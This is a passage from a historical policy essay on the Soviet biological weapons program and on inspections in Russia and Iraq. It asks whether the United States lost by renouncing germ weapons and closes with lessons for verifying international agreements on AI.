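Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit Biopreparat, and the two sides then spent months negotiating which sites the experts would visit, how many people would go, how long they could stay, what they could record and which vaccinations they needed. Kelly writes that the Soviet authorities used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories for each institute.

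In January 1991 the joint team visited four institutes, in Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad, which it chose because Pasechnik knew them well. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers, supposedly because of quarantine rules. The two sides also argued over another chamber, which was built to withstand explosions and would have been hard to explain at a civilian institute.

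The most serious incident happened at Vector, the virus institute in Koltsovo, Siberia, where Nikolai Ustinov had died in 1988. Technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. Under an arrangement with the World Health Organization, only one laboratory in the United States and one in Moscow were supposed to have the virus, so its presence at Vector broke that arrangement. The officials could not properly explain why it was there.

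In Leningrad, at Pasechnik's old institute, officials said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that some suspicious machinery was for processing salt. They also misrepresented the institute's work on plague. These explanations were weak, but the visitors had no time to refute them. They could not examine documents, the two sides disagreed about taking samples, and conversations with the staff were stilted. According to Hoffman, the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived.

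The British and American governments therefore learned a good deal from the visits, though the visits proved little to anyone else. Because the team could compare what it saw with Pasechnik's account, an evasive answer about a room he had described was informative. Without a defector's help, a team might have come away with only an impression that its hosts were secretive.

The Soviet government insisted on a return visit. In December 1991, days before the Soviet Union dissolved, its delegation toured four American sites: Dugway, Fort Detrick, the old plant at Pine Bluff and a company in Pennsylvania that made vaccines for the military. At Pine Bluff the visitors found dilapidated storage bunkers and derelict filling lines. They reported that the United States had a mothballed capability. Kelly calls their report an obvious attempt to match the Western complaints.

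Ken Alibek, a member of the delegation who had helped to hide the program from the foreign visitors in January, drew the opposite conclusion. He later wrote that the trip convinced him that the Americans really had given up their weapons. He resigned soon after his return and left for the United States in 1992. Pasechnik had known a handful of institutes well, but Alibek had helped run the whole organization, so he could describe how the parts fitted together and what had happened since 1989.

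### Yeltsin and the Trilateral Statement

When Yeltsin took over in Moscow, he had less to lose by telling the truth, since he could blame the program on his predecessors. According to Leitenberg, the Americans pushed him into a public admission. He said that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program and that it had continued until March 1992. On April 11 he issued a decree ordering it to stop. He also promised Bush and John Major, the new British prime minister, that he would dismiss the officers who had run it.

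Yeltsin did not dismiss the officers who had advised him in January 1992 to continue the program. More people defected, and by September the British and American governments had concluded that the work was still going on. They sent senior officials to Moscow, and on September 14 the three governments published the Trilateral Statement.

Russia said that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines, closed its test facilities and dissolved the Defense Ministry department that had been in charge. Yeltsin ordered an investigation of Pasechnik's old institute. Russia also promised to give more information about the past program, including corrections to the declaration it had made to the Convention's other members. It agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets.

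The promise about military sites was looser, because the three governments left it to working groups to arrange reciprocal visits. Leitenberg treats the statement as a commitment to open the Defense Ministry's laboratories, and the British and American governments certainly expected that access. But the Russian negotiators could delay by arguing about the terms, and they ran the talks "into the ground" between 1993 and 1996. The talks then stopped, before any British or American inspectors had seen the military institutes.

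Kelly blames Russia's unwillingness to account for either the Soviet program or what Russia had inherited from it. Leitenberg also blames Yeltsin, who had lost interest long before the end despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton. The generals had strong reasons to avoid a full account. It would have shown that they had lied to their government as well as to foreigners, and it might have exposed work they wanted to keep.

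The demand for reciprocity gave Russia a respectable way to refuse access to its sites, because it could ask for access that it knew the Americans and British would not like to give. Both had secrets to protect in their defense laboratories and drug companies, and Kelly found that confidentiality caused more trouble than the visits themselves. The Western governments might have opened more of their own sites to test whether Russia would reciprocate. This probably would not have worked, because the 1991 delegation had already looked at rusting American equipment and called it a threat.

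### What inspectors managed in Iraq

In the same years, inspectors had much more success in Iraq. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its biological weapons and set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure it did. The inspectors could go anywhere without notice, take samples, demand documents and question staff. Iraq could not sell its oil freely until the Council was satisfied.

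Iraqi officials said at first that they had done only a little defensive research and that Al Hakam, their main germ factory, made animal feed. Inspectors doubted this, and trade records gave them the decisive evidence. They asked foreign companies what they had sold to Iraq and learned that the country had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Iraqi officials could not account for the difference, and in July 1995 they admitted producing germs for an offensive program.

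Iraq still denied having put any biological agents into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had overseen the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with them. The commission had Al Hakam demolished the following year.

Smithson argues that UNSCOM disproved the conventional wisdom that biological inspections cannot work. The case does show that dual-use equipment need not defeat inspectors who have enough time and power. Officials in Leningrad and at Al Hakam both claimed that their equipment was for harmless products. The team in Leningrad had to leave with only that explanation, while the inspectors in Iraq could return, ask for invoices and check the Iraqis' answers against the suppliers'.

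Even so, the inspectors took four years to get an admission from a defeated country with a much smaller program, and they needed a defector's help to get the rest. They also had leverage that no treaty provides, because Iraq was under an embargo that only the Security Council could lift. Russia had nuclear weapons and a veto in the Council, so nobody could have imposed such terms on it. The closest substitute for that leverage was Russia's need for money.

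Kelly, who worked in both countries, writes that the lessons from Russia contributed indirectly to the strategy in Iraq. Those lessons also influenced British ideas for the inspection protocol that the Convention's members failed to adopt in 2001.

### What Western money bought

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Biopreparat's institutes lost most of their state funding, and their scientists went unpaid or left. The United States and the European Union feared that Iran, Iraq or others might hire the scientists, so they offered them grants for civilian research. Much of this money went through the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 to give former weapons scientists peaceful work.

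The grants also gave Westerners access to the institutes. Donors wanted to see what they were paying for, and foreign scientists who worked with the institutes returned year after year. Leitenberg writes that these visits assured Western governments that the former Biopreparat and agricultural sites were doing legitimate research and commercial work. He adds that there was apparently "virtually no proliferation" from the Soviet program.

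The second claim is less certain than the first, because a scientist who sells advice abroad may leave no trace. A grant also does not give the donor a right to inspect every room. But it is much harder to keep up a cover story with a colleague who works in the laboratory for months than with a delegation that leaves in a few days. Such collaboration therefore provides better evidence about the civilian institutes than anything the Trilateral Statement produced.

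The Americans could do more outside Russia, because the new governments there had no program to protect and were glad to be rid of the old Soviet sites. Kazakhstan let the United States dismantle the plant at Stepnogorsk. In 2002 an American-funded team cleaned up pits where the Soviet army had buried anthrax on Vozrozhdeniye Island, which by then was part of Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan.

The Russian Ministry of Defense has not opened its own institutes, including the three main ones at Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) and Sergiev Posad (formerly Zagorsk). These institutes existed for decades before Biopreparat and did not depend on it. Outsiders can say with some confidence that Biopreparat's weapons work ended, but they cannot say the same of the whole Soviet program while the military institutes stay closed.

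### Russia's compliance today

The American government's accusations against Russia have become more definite over time. In 2014 Leitenberg wrote that its annual declarations continued to question Russian compliance. In April 2025 the State Department reported that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program", in violation of both the ban on weapons and the duty to destroy old ones. It wrote that Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program and could produce and use agents for a range of military purposes. The United States held no talks with Russia about this in 2024. It had instead imposed sanctions, most recently in May of that year, on government bodies and companies that it linked to Russia's chemical and biological weapons.

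The department gave several public reasons. In its yearly declarations under the Convention, Russia has never mentioned its military biological sites or any testing there, and it has consistently written "nothing new to declare" about biodefense. It has not shown that it destroyed what it inherited from the Soviet program, has made it a crime to disclose information about that program, and is renovating Soviet-era facilities.

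These facts support the charge that Russia has not accounted for the Soviet program. They are weaker evidence that it is making weapons now, since a government could hide past violations without committing new ones. The State Department may have better classified evidence, but readers have to take this on trust. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, a Federation of American Scientists critique of the 2020 edition, also criticized the department for publishing so little evidence. In 1984, the US government was right about the Soviet program but wrong about yellow rain in the same document.

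Some of the newer evidence comes from commercial satellite images. In October 2024 *The Washington Post* reported a large expansion at Sergiev Posad-6, the site of the army's virus institute, according to Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia*. The Lowy Institute's summary of the findings describes ten new buildings with more than 250,000 square feet of space, several of which look like laboratories for extremely dangerous germs. Work seems to have begun in the months after Russia failed to capture Kyiv in 2022. Four of the buildings have dozens of air handling units on their roofs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Russia Greatly Expands Secret Military Facility for Biological Weapon Research*.

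NTI's *Russian Biological Facility Build-up Underscores Need for Enhanced Transparency* also finds the images consistent with a high-containment laboratory. People inside will probably handle dangerous germs, but the images don't show why. Developing vaccines against Ebola would require the same ventilation. The site's history makes a possible military purpose more worrying than it would be elsewhere, and Russia could ease that concern by letting foreign scientists in.

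Russia denies the charge. The head of the site has called it part of the country's "biological defense system", according to The Geopost, and the Defense Ministry says that it protects troops and civilians from disease. In 2012, however, Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among the new types that Russia should develop. This led Zilinskas to ask whether Russia might start a third generation of biological weapons, after those of 1928 and the 1970s. But Putin also listed "geophysical" and "psychophysical" weapons, and his remark reads more like a list of futuristic ideas than a description of a program. His government never clarified it.

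Russian officials also still accuse the United States of working on biological weapons in Ukraine, a charge that failed in the Security Council in 2022. In June 2026 the Defense Ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported the charge, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had announced an investigation of American funding for 120 laboratories abroad, more than 40 of them in Ukraine. The Russian ministry pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax, Ebola and other diseases. RT's *МИД* (2026) reported that in October a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that Moscow was still waiting for American answers.

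Neither a list of germs nor the ventilation at Sergiev Posad shows that a laboratory makes weapons. The case against Russia is still considerably stronger, because Sergiev Posad belongs to the army, once developed virus weapons and has never let inspectors in.

A death in Siberia in the autumn of 2026 showed how little outsiders can learn even about Russia's civilian laboratories. Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old researcher at the anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, died of an infection. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that the authorities initially monitored nearly 200 of her contacts and that Russia denied a laboratory accident. The World Health Organization asked for details, and so did the State Department, according to *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (Knox, 2026). By mid-October officials had ruled out pneumonic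 plague but had not named the cause, according to *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Nothing in these reports suggests that she was working on weapons. But foreign doctors who wanted to know what had killed her had to ask the Russian government and wait for its answer, much as American diplomats did after Sverdlovsk.

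## Was the United States harmed by keeping its promise?

Keeping its promise probably did the United States little harm. The Soviet program endangered American troops and allies, and in some circumstances Americans at home, but American biological weapons would have done little to reduce that danger. Poor intelligence and small vaccine stocks were clearer failures, and the United States could have corrected both without biological weapons.

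The way to judge whether the United States lost by complying with the Convention is to ask if it would have been safer keeping its arsenal while the Soviet Union built the same secret program. The United States would also have been safer if the Soviet Union had complied, but the harm in that comparison comes from the Soviet violation. The answer therefore depends on how dangerous the Soviet program was and how much of that danger American biological weapons would have removed.

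### What could Soviet weapons reach?

Ken Alibek gave the most alarming account of Soviet war plans. As Smithson summarizes it, Soviet doctrine for a total war called for striking some American and NATO targets with both nuclear and biological weapons, and others with only one of the two. In 1989 Alibek and the general in charge of the 15th Directorate revised the list of agents for each type of target. Smallpox and plague, which spread from person to person, were for cities. Tularemia, glanders and Venezuelan equine encephalitis were for reinforcements and supply bases behind the front, which medium bombers would attack. Anthrax and Marburg virus could be used against either. Alibek said that missiles would carry the agents meant for cities, and that a 1988 decision had assigned those agents to the SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile that could hit the United States.

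Leitenberg found no evidence that such a warhead existed. The weapons he could confirm were for aircraft that could reach no part of the United States except Alaska.

Both accounts may be partly true. Planners can assign a weapon to a missile before engineers have made it work, and Alibek knew more about the lists of agents than about the rocket forces. But the Soviet Union could not have carried out a biological missile attack on Chicago without a working warhead, so Leitenberg's finding is the better guide to what it could have done in 1989.

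The likely targets were therefore Europe and China. The weapons were still a serious danger to the United States, which had several hundred thousand troops in Europe and had promised to defend its NATO allies. Range also matters less for a contagious disease. The United States stopped routinely vaccinating children against smallpox in 1972, so an epidemic that began among soldiers in Germany could have crossed the Atlantic with people returning home.

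A saboteur could have spread germs without a bomber. According to Smithson, Vladimir Pasechnik indicated that Soviet doctrine may have included secretly releasing germs in cities in a way Moscow could deny. A later report by Russia's foreign intelligence service described similar attacks on an enemy's crops and livestock. Neither source establishes that the Soviet Union had prepared such an operation against the United States.

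Most of the danger depended on a major war. In 1969 the CIA thought that Warsaw Pact commanders might get permission to use biological weapons if their forces were being driven back, but that political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. Smithson says this estimate was badly wrong, because Alibek described much more ambitious plans. The CIA certainly misjudged what the Soviet military was about to build. It is harder to say whether the agency also misjudged what Soviet leaders would have been willing to do, since no one outside Russia has seen the war plans.

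### The argument for renouncing whatever Moscow did

In 1969 most of Nixon's advisers thought the United States should give up its biological weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Their reasoning can be shown in a table with one cell for each combination of the two countries' choices. The table assumes that American nuclear weapons already deter a Soviet biological attack.

| | Soviet Union renounces | Soviet Union keeps its weapons |
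|---|---|---|
| **United States renounces** | There is no Soviet germ threat. The United States spends nothing on germ weapons. | There is a Soviet germ threat, which nuclear weapons deter. The United States spends nothing on germ weapons. |
| **United States keeps its weapons** | There is no Soviet germ threat. The United States pays for weapons it does not need and gives other countries an example to copy. | There is a Soviet germ threat, which nuclear weapons deter. The United States pays for weapons that add no deterrence and gives other countries an example to copy. |

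The United States could decide only whether to keep its own biological weapons, not what the Soviet Union did. Renouncing them was better in either case, because keeping them costs money and leads other countries to copy the United States, without making it any safer. Game theorists call a choice that is best whatever the other player does dominant. In the usual model of an arms race, by contrast, arming is the dominant choice for each side, although both would prefer that neither had armed.

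The two countries ended up in the top right cell, where the United States kept its promise and the Soviet Union cheated. The United States would have preferred the top left, where both kept their promises. But if it had rebuilt its arsenal in response to the cheating, the two countries would have moved to the bottom right, which is worse on these assumptions.

In the table, the Soviet choice does not depend on the American one. If American restraint had tempted the Soviet government to cheat, the top row would be less attractive than it looks, but the surviving evidence suggests other motives.

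The argument is also sensitive to the assumption that American germs added no deterrence at all. Let C be the yearly cost of keeping the weapons and L the loss from a Soviet germ attack. Let p be the yearly chance of an attack if the United States keeps its weapons, and q the chance if it gives them up. Keeping them is worthwhile if

(q − p) × L > C.

The old program cost about $36 million a year. If an attack would have done $1 trillion of damage, roughly the yearly output of the American economy in 1969, the weapons would have paid for themselves by lowering the yearly chance of an attack by about one in 28,000. Nobody can estimate a chance that finely, so the budget savings were a poor reason to give the weapons up.

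The same calculation applies to Matthew Meselson's fear that poorer countries would copy American weapons. If the American program raised the chance of an equally destructive attack by some other country more than it lowered the chance of a Soviet one, it was not worth having even if it cost nothing. The case for renunciation therefore depends on judging that American biological weapons added almost nothing to nuclear deterrence and that an American program made it easier or more tempting for other countries to start their own.

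The Soviet program supports the second judgment. Leitenberg writes that the Pentagon carelessly published technical details of its germ munitions in 1962 and 1972, and that the Soviet military apparently obtained and copied them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design. In 2001 the American government moved to reclassify many papers from the old program, but it could not recall copies that had been circulating for more than 35 years. The United States had done some of the Soviet Union's development work, and would probably have given away more if its own program had continued.

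### Small attacks and hidden ones

The threat of nuclear retaliation was believable against a germ attack that killed much of an American city's population, if the United States knew who had done it, but it was less believable against a limited attack. If Soviet bombers had spread an incapacitating disease around NATO's supply ports and few people had died, a president might well have refused to start a nuclear war over it, and Soviet planners might have counted on that refusal. In 1969, General Wheeler had wanted to keep biological weapons for this kind of case.

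American biological weapons would have been a weak response to a Soviet attack. They would have taken days or weeks to act, while NATO's aircraft could have struck back with conventional bombs within hours, and many of the victims would have been civilians in central Europe. Soviet troops were also relatively well protected. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet for Congress and the public, reported that the Soviet ground forces had 45,000 chemical troops to help the army operate on contaminated ground. It also said that the Soviet Union had vaccines or antidotes for many of the diseases it might use, and that ordinary Soviet suits and masks would protect most soldiers from them. The American and Soviet lists of agents overlapped heavily, so the same equipment would have made American retaliation less effective.

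Later presidents did not seem to miss the ability to retaliate in kind. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would give up chemical retaliation too, once a treaty banning chemical weapons took effect with the Soviet Union as a member. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, writes that observers expected the United States to answer a chemical attack with massive conventional bombing instead. He also cites press reports that American military doctrine since 1993 had allowed nuclear retaliation against a chemical or biological attack, although the government had not officially said so. The Pentagon was evidently still relying on the same nuclear threat as Nixon's advisers. The lack of an official statement also suggests that the threat was awkward to make openly, which gives Wheeler some support.

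Nuclear deterrence is less reliable against a hidden attack. If an epidemic broke out in Chicago and the president only suspected Moscow, he could hardly launch missiles. He would probably not launch them over a cattle disease either, even if he were sure who had spread it.

The president would have needed to know who was behind a secret attack before retaliating, and a biological arsenal would not have helped identify the culprit. Someone who wanted to keep the arsenal could argue that, because biological weapons are deniable, the United States could have answered a secret attack with another without risking open war, and that Soviet leaders who expected this might have held back. But a lower threshold for retaliation also makes an attack on the wrong country more likely.

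The United States had a poor record of identifying biological attacks. The "yellow rain" that it said was a toxin weapon was most likely bee droppings. If the United States had kept toxins and a policy of retaliating in kind, some officials might have wanted to use them in response.

Doctors, laboratories and vaccines are more useful against a hidden attack. They can limit the damage before anyone knows whether the outbreak is natural, and laboratory work may help trace its source. A country can have all of them without an offensive program.

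### What if there had been a war?

As far as anyone has shown, the Soviet Union never used the weapons it built after 1972. Some judgments about harm depend heavily on this. No American died from a Soviet biological weapon, but thousands might have in a European war. Thin vaccine stocks did little damage only because nobody attacked. If the Soviet Union had used smallpox in a war in the 1980s, historians would judge American preparations in the 1970s very harshly.

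Nor does the long peace prove that nuclear weapons deterred a germ attack. Soviet leaders may never have come close to ordering one.

A war could have made American biological weapons look more necessary in hindsight, but other conclusions would still hold. Officials could see in 1969 that biological weapons acted slowly and that a victim might not know who had attacked. American publications had already helped Soviet weapons designers.

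The Gulf War of 1991 provides a little evidence. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, but it did not use them against the American-led coalition, even though the United States had no biological weapons. Iraq's leaders may have feared nuclear retaliation or the loss of their regime, or doubted that the weapons would work. The case shows only that the lack of an American biological arsenal did not bring on an attack in a war where Iraq had a strong motive to try anything.

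### The critics of the 1980s

During the Reagan administration, several officials and writers argued that the thinking of 1969 was out of date. William Kucewicz made this case in "Beyond 'Yellow Rain'", an eight-part series that *The Wall Street Journal* published in April and May 1984. He used interviews with Soviet emigrants and published Soviet research. According to ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare*, Kucewicz reported that Yuri Ovchinnikov had overseen the creation of three laboratories for the military use of genetics, in Moscow, in Leningrad and near Novosibirsk, and that Soviet scientists were trying to clone cobra venom. In *Word From Behind the Iron Curtain*, Kucewicz (1985) added that a few Soviet scientists had taken great risks to warn a visiting Western colleague about the program.

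One objection at the time was that laboratories in many countries were studying snake and scorpion venoms. This was fair, because Ovchinnikov's published papers looked like ordinary biochemistry and proved nothing about weapons. But Kucewicz was right about what mattered most: the Soviet Union was trying to make weapons by genetic engineering, Ovchinnikov had promoted the idea, and Biopreparat had institutes in Leningrad and near Novosibirsk. Readers in 1984 had some reason to doubt him, because the series linked this true story to the yellow rain charge, which already looked weak.

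Douglas Feith, a Defense Department official, made the argument to Congress in August 1986. He said the old view of biological weapons as militarily insignificant was "now quite unsustainable", and that scientists could design germs for every kind of combat, from special operations to battles between armies. If so, Nixon had given up the weapons just before genetic engineering made them useful.

In a booklet published the same year, the Defense Intelligence Agency said that the Soviet effort was far too large to have a peaceful explanation and that offensive work had not declined since the Convention took effect. The agency also warned that Soviet scientists could alter germs so that existing American vaccines would not work against them.

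The case that the United States was harmed was strong. It had given up its weapons because it thought them nearly useless, and then joined a treaty with no inspections. The Soviet Union had kept working, using techniques that did not exist in 1969. When the Americans complained, they had no way under the treaty to find out more or to make the work stop. Meanwhile, many people in the West had concluded that biological warfare was a solved problem.

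The critics were closer to the truth than most of their opponents, but they still made large mistakes. The Defense Intelligence Agency repeated the yellow rain charge and a report of 1,000 or more anthrax cases at Sverdlovsk. It also said the Ministry of Defense ran the production plants the agency had identified, although Biopreparat ran several of them under civilian cover.

Meselson replied to this line of argument in a September 1986 interview, Arms Control Today's *The Search for Yellow Rain*. He was badly wrong to say that there was "not a single substantiated violation" of the Convention, but his main argument did not depend on Soviet honesty. He argued that the United States had nuclear weapons and large conventional forces, so germ weapons would add nothing important to its deterrent. If advances in biology made such weapons stronger and easier to produce, that was a reason to try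 harder to keep other countries from wanting them. An American program would give those countries both a reason and an excuse to seek them.

In this exchange, each side was strong where the other was weak.

Feith described Soviet activities more accurately, but Meselson had the better view of how the United States should respond. Improved Soviet biological weapons would have made American vaccines and intelligence more valuable, but would not have made American biological weapons much better at deterring an attack, because the problems of delay and identification would have remained.

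The Reagan administration's choices support this reading. It believed that the Soviet Union was cheating, but it left Nixon's renunciation in place, spent more on defense, and did not ask for new biological weapons. It treated chemical weapons differently. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal* complained that the United States had stopped making chemical munitions in 1969 in the hope that Moscow would stop too. The administration agreed that the stockpile needed replacing and asked Congress for $201 million for new chemical weapons in fiscal year 1987.

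### Did the United States neglect its defenses?

Nixon had promised to continue defensive research, but for about a decade the government spent no more than $25 million a year on it. This was less than the old program had cost, while the Soviet program was growing quickly. The budget then more than tripled between fiscal years 1981 and 1987.

Despite increased funding, the military did not have enough vaccine even against well-known threats such as anthrax when American troops went to the Persian Gulf in 1990 and 1991. Congress's auditors criticized the program for researching agents that American intelligence did not consider likely threats. In 1991 Congress limited such research to a fifth of the program's work.

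The renunciation may have contributed to the neglect of biological defense in the 1970s. Because of it, biological specialists lost much of their standing within the armed services, and a signed treaty made their work seem less urgent. Leitenberg recalls that the arms control community largely thought biological warfare had "been removed from the scene". But the shortage in the Gulf came after ten years of rising budgets, so it had more to do with how officials spent the money. An American offensive program would also have competed with vaccine work for laboratories and staff.

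Neglected biodefense is the most plausible harm. It was also the easiest to avoid, because neither Nixon's order nor the Convention restricted vaccines or detectors.

Expanding the defenses also did the United States political harm. In 1984 the Army used a budget procedure meant for minor changes to seek money for a new laboratory at Dugway, where it would test airborne germs. Critics suspected an offensive purpose. William Beisel, a senior scientist at Fort Detrick, told a reporter that the difference between defensive and offensive work "all comes down to intent". This was accurate, but it was unlikely to reassure a foreign government. *Biowar treaty in danger*, an article written for the Convention's review conference in 1991, describes the growth of defensive programs in both blocs as part of a revival of military interest in germs. The American government could have reduced this suspicion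 by explaining its projects more openly.

### Would an American program have prevented surprise?

The critics who warned about genetic engineering were partly worried that if American scientists stopped thinking about its offensive uses, they might not recognize what their Soviet counterparts could do.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history describes American intelligence on the Soviet program in the 1970s as meager and often of dubious value, and only a little better in the 1980s. But it had been just as weak when the United States still had its own weapons. The working arsenal at Pine Bluff had not helped analysts learn what the Soviets were doing at Kirov or Sverdlovsk. A 1954 American estimate showed no knowledge of specific Soviet germ programs. In a 1963 estimate, analysts reported that they had found no factory for mass-producing agents and had too little evidence for a firm judgment.

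The underlying science was not a secret either. American laboratories led the world in genetic engineering, and Ovchinnikov was trying to catch up with them. The United States did not know how many people the Soviet government had put to work on weapons, or where, and it needed someone like Pasechnik to find out.

The surprise may also have been less dangerous than the critics feared, since genetic engineering had added few, if any, new germs to the Soviet arsenal by 1990. At worst, American doctors could have faced infections that their usual drugs would not cure, and American germ weapons would not have helped those patients.

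### Bargaining and trust

The Soviet Union probably would not have agreed to inspections in 1972 even if the United States had kept its biological weapons to trade for them. Leitenberg writes that the Soviet Union would not consider on-site verification until the 1986 Stockholm agreement on military exercises in Europe and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

This objection is stronger for the late 1980s. If the United States had kept its biological weapons until Gorbachev began accepting inspectors at missile bases, it might have negotiated a ban with inspections, like the chemical weapons treaty that governments signed in January 1993. This is perhaps the best argument that renouncing early did harm. But in the meantime, both countries could have legally developed biological weapons for another 15 years or more. Gorbachev also hid the biological program while he was opening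 missile sites. In 1986 his ambassador told the Convention's members that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons and did no research to develop them. A government that lied about this might also have signed a treaty with inspections and then obstructed the inspectors, as Russia later did under the Trilateral Statement.

Western governments finally got some results in Moscow by using money as leverage. Leitenberg attributes the partial halt in 1992 to American and British pressure and to a law that restricted American aid. Under the law, Russia could get help destroying its strategic weapons only if the American president certified that Russia was committed to complying with its arms control agreements. Keeping an old stock of tularemia would have given the United States little additional leverage.

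The violation also damaged trust in other treaties. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* reproduces President Reagan's finding of December 1985 that the Soviet Union had broken legal obligations and political commitments, including the Convention, nuclear agreements, and the Helsinki accords on security and human rights. Opponents of arms control could point to the Convention as proof that Moscow signed agreements it did not intend to keep.

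Yet Reagan signed the missile treaty two years later, and it provided for detailed inspections. The distrust seems to have made American negotiators more demanding without making them give up on treaties. The damage came from the Soviet violations and the Convention's lack of inspections. The United States could have destroyed its weapons in 1971 and still refused to sign an unverified treaty, so signing the Convention exposed it to this damage more than giving up the arsenal did.

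### Did the weapons spread?

Meselson and others had hoped that American restraint would discourage other countries from developing biological weapons. But by the end of the 1980s, according to Leitenberg, half a dozen or more had decided to do so.

Iraq shows why an American example had limited influence. Smithson writes that Iraqi leaders turned to germs after Israel bombed their nuclear reactor in 1981, because they wanted a way to deter Israel. They saw Iran as an even greater enemy, and their use of poison gas against Iranian troops encouraged them to try germs as well. She estimates that about 500 people worked in the Iraqi program, compared with about 65,000 in the Soviet one. A government with Iraq's fears and such a small program could have gone ahead whatever the United States did.

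The American renunciation may have dissuaded some countries from building biological weapons, but no one can count how many might have built them if the United States had kept its own. This benefit is therefore plausible but unproven.

The collapse of the Soviet Union created another danger, that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their knowledge abroad. Little of this seems to have happened, and American biological weapons could not have stopped a Russian scientist from taking a job in a country such as Iran.

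The knowledge also stayed in Russia. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* argues that there is no sign that Russia ever ended its program, and that modern gene editing would make such a program more dangerous. If Russia still has one, the Soviet violation remains a threat. The United States still faces much the same choice as in 1969. It can respond with intelligence, medicine, conventional forces and nuclear weapons, and a new biological arsenal would have the same defects as the old one.

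### What each side got for its choice

The United States saved some money. At the 1969 rate of $36 million a year, the old program would have cost about $800 million between 1970 and 1991, before inflation. This is small compared with the American defense budget, and part of the saving went to defensive research. A force large enough to matter in a war would have cost considerably more.

Closing the production lines also removed a possible source of accidents like the one at Sverdlovsk. Defensive laboratories have risks too. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick.

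The greatest political gain was a rule that the Soviet government could not openly reject. Because Moscow had signed the Convention, it had to deny having the weapons, so it could not use them to frighten its neighbors or bargain with Washington. When the program came to light, Western leaders could demand its end without offering anything similar in return. Yeltsin then had to present its closure as meeting Russia's legal obligations.

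The program harmed the Soviet Union more than any other country. In 1987, when the economy was already struggling, Gorbachev approved a five-year plan worth a billion dollars. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, thought germs were very cheap compared with other weapons, and for a superpower they were. The program also took many of the country's best young biologists away from open research. Smithson writes that they worked long hours and received vaccines with harsh side effects.

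The Soviet Union's secret weapons could not deter an enemy who did not know about them. In 1992 Russia had to admit to what Leitenberg calls a "gross, generic violation" of the Convention, the only such admission by a superpower about a postwar arms control treaty. The program's confirmed victims, at Sverdlovsk and in the laboratories, were Soviet citizens.

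## What does the case imply for restraint on AI?

A government may cheat on a ban that nobody can check, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons, and it would have more reason to cheat on a ban on AI. The United States came to little harm by keeping its promise anyway, but largely because germ weapons were of so little use to it. Advanced AI is very useful, so a country that held back alone for long could lose much more.

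### What researchers have concluded

In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues look for lessons in five arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties, the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, and the Convention. They call Biopreparat the most significant breach of the Convention and say it went undetected because the treaty relied on self-reporting and had no robust verification. They conclude that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification, such as on-site inspections and continuous monitoring.

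That conclusion is sound, but some of the history behind it is wrong. They say Biopreparat had more than 50,000 employees, which is closer to the figure for the whole Soviet program. They also say the Soviet Union had prepared germs for intercontinental missiles, although Leitenberg found no evidence of a working germ warhead. The second mistake matters more because it makes the cheating look more rewarding than it was.

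Other cases show that inspections do not guarantee compliance. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined a treaty with inspectors. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. But the IAEA could then inspect the sites and confirm the violation, which nobody could do at Sverdlovsk in 1980.

Later work mostly takes the same lesson from the Convention. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls it a compelling case study and says military AI will probably be even harder to check, because software is intangible, developers change it quickly, and the same system may have civilian and military uses. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed how treaties end, including the Convention, and found that none of those he studied set conditions for ending the treaty altogether.

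At least one AI paper, the workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), wrongly lists the Convention among treaties with third-party verification. The Convention has no such verification, but a reader who believed the paper would conclude that inspectors had missed the whole Soviet program.

Defectors did more than anyone else to expose the Soviet program, and several recent papers suggest ways to help such people come forward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes asylum for those who report violations, and reporting channels that work under heavy state surveillance. It rates these measures, along with interviews by inspectors, as highly feasible within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends regular meetings between inspectors and employees, and adds that intelligence agencies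 can work without the suspected country's cooperation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join.

Asylum would have helped few of Vladimir Pasechnik's colleagues, because very few could leave the country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also proposes that leaders publicly declare secret AI research a serious offense, even when a superior orders it. Such declarations are of little use when the leaders themselves approve the work, as Soviet leaders did.

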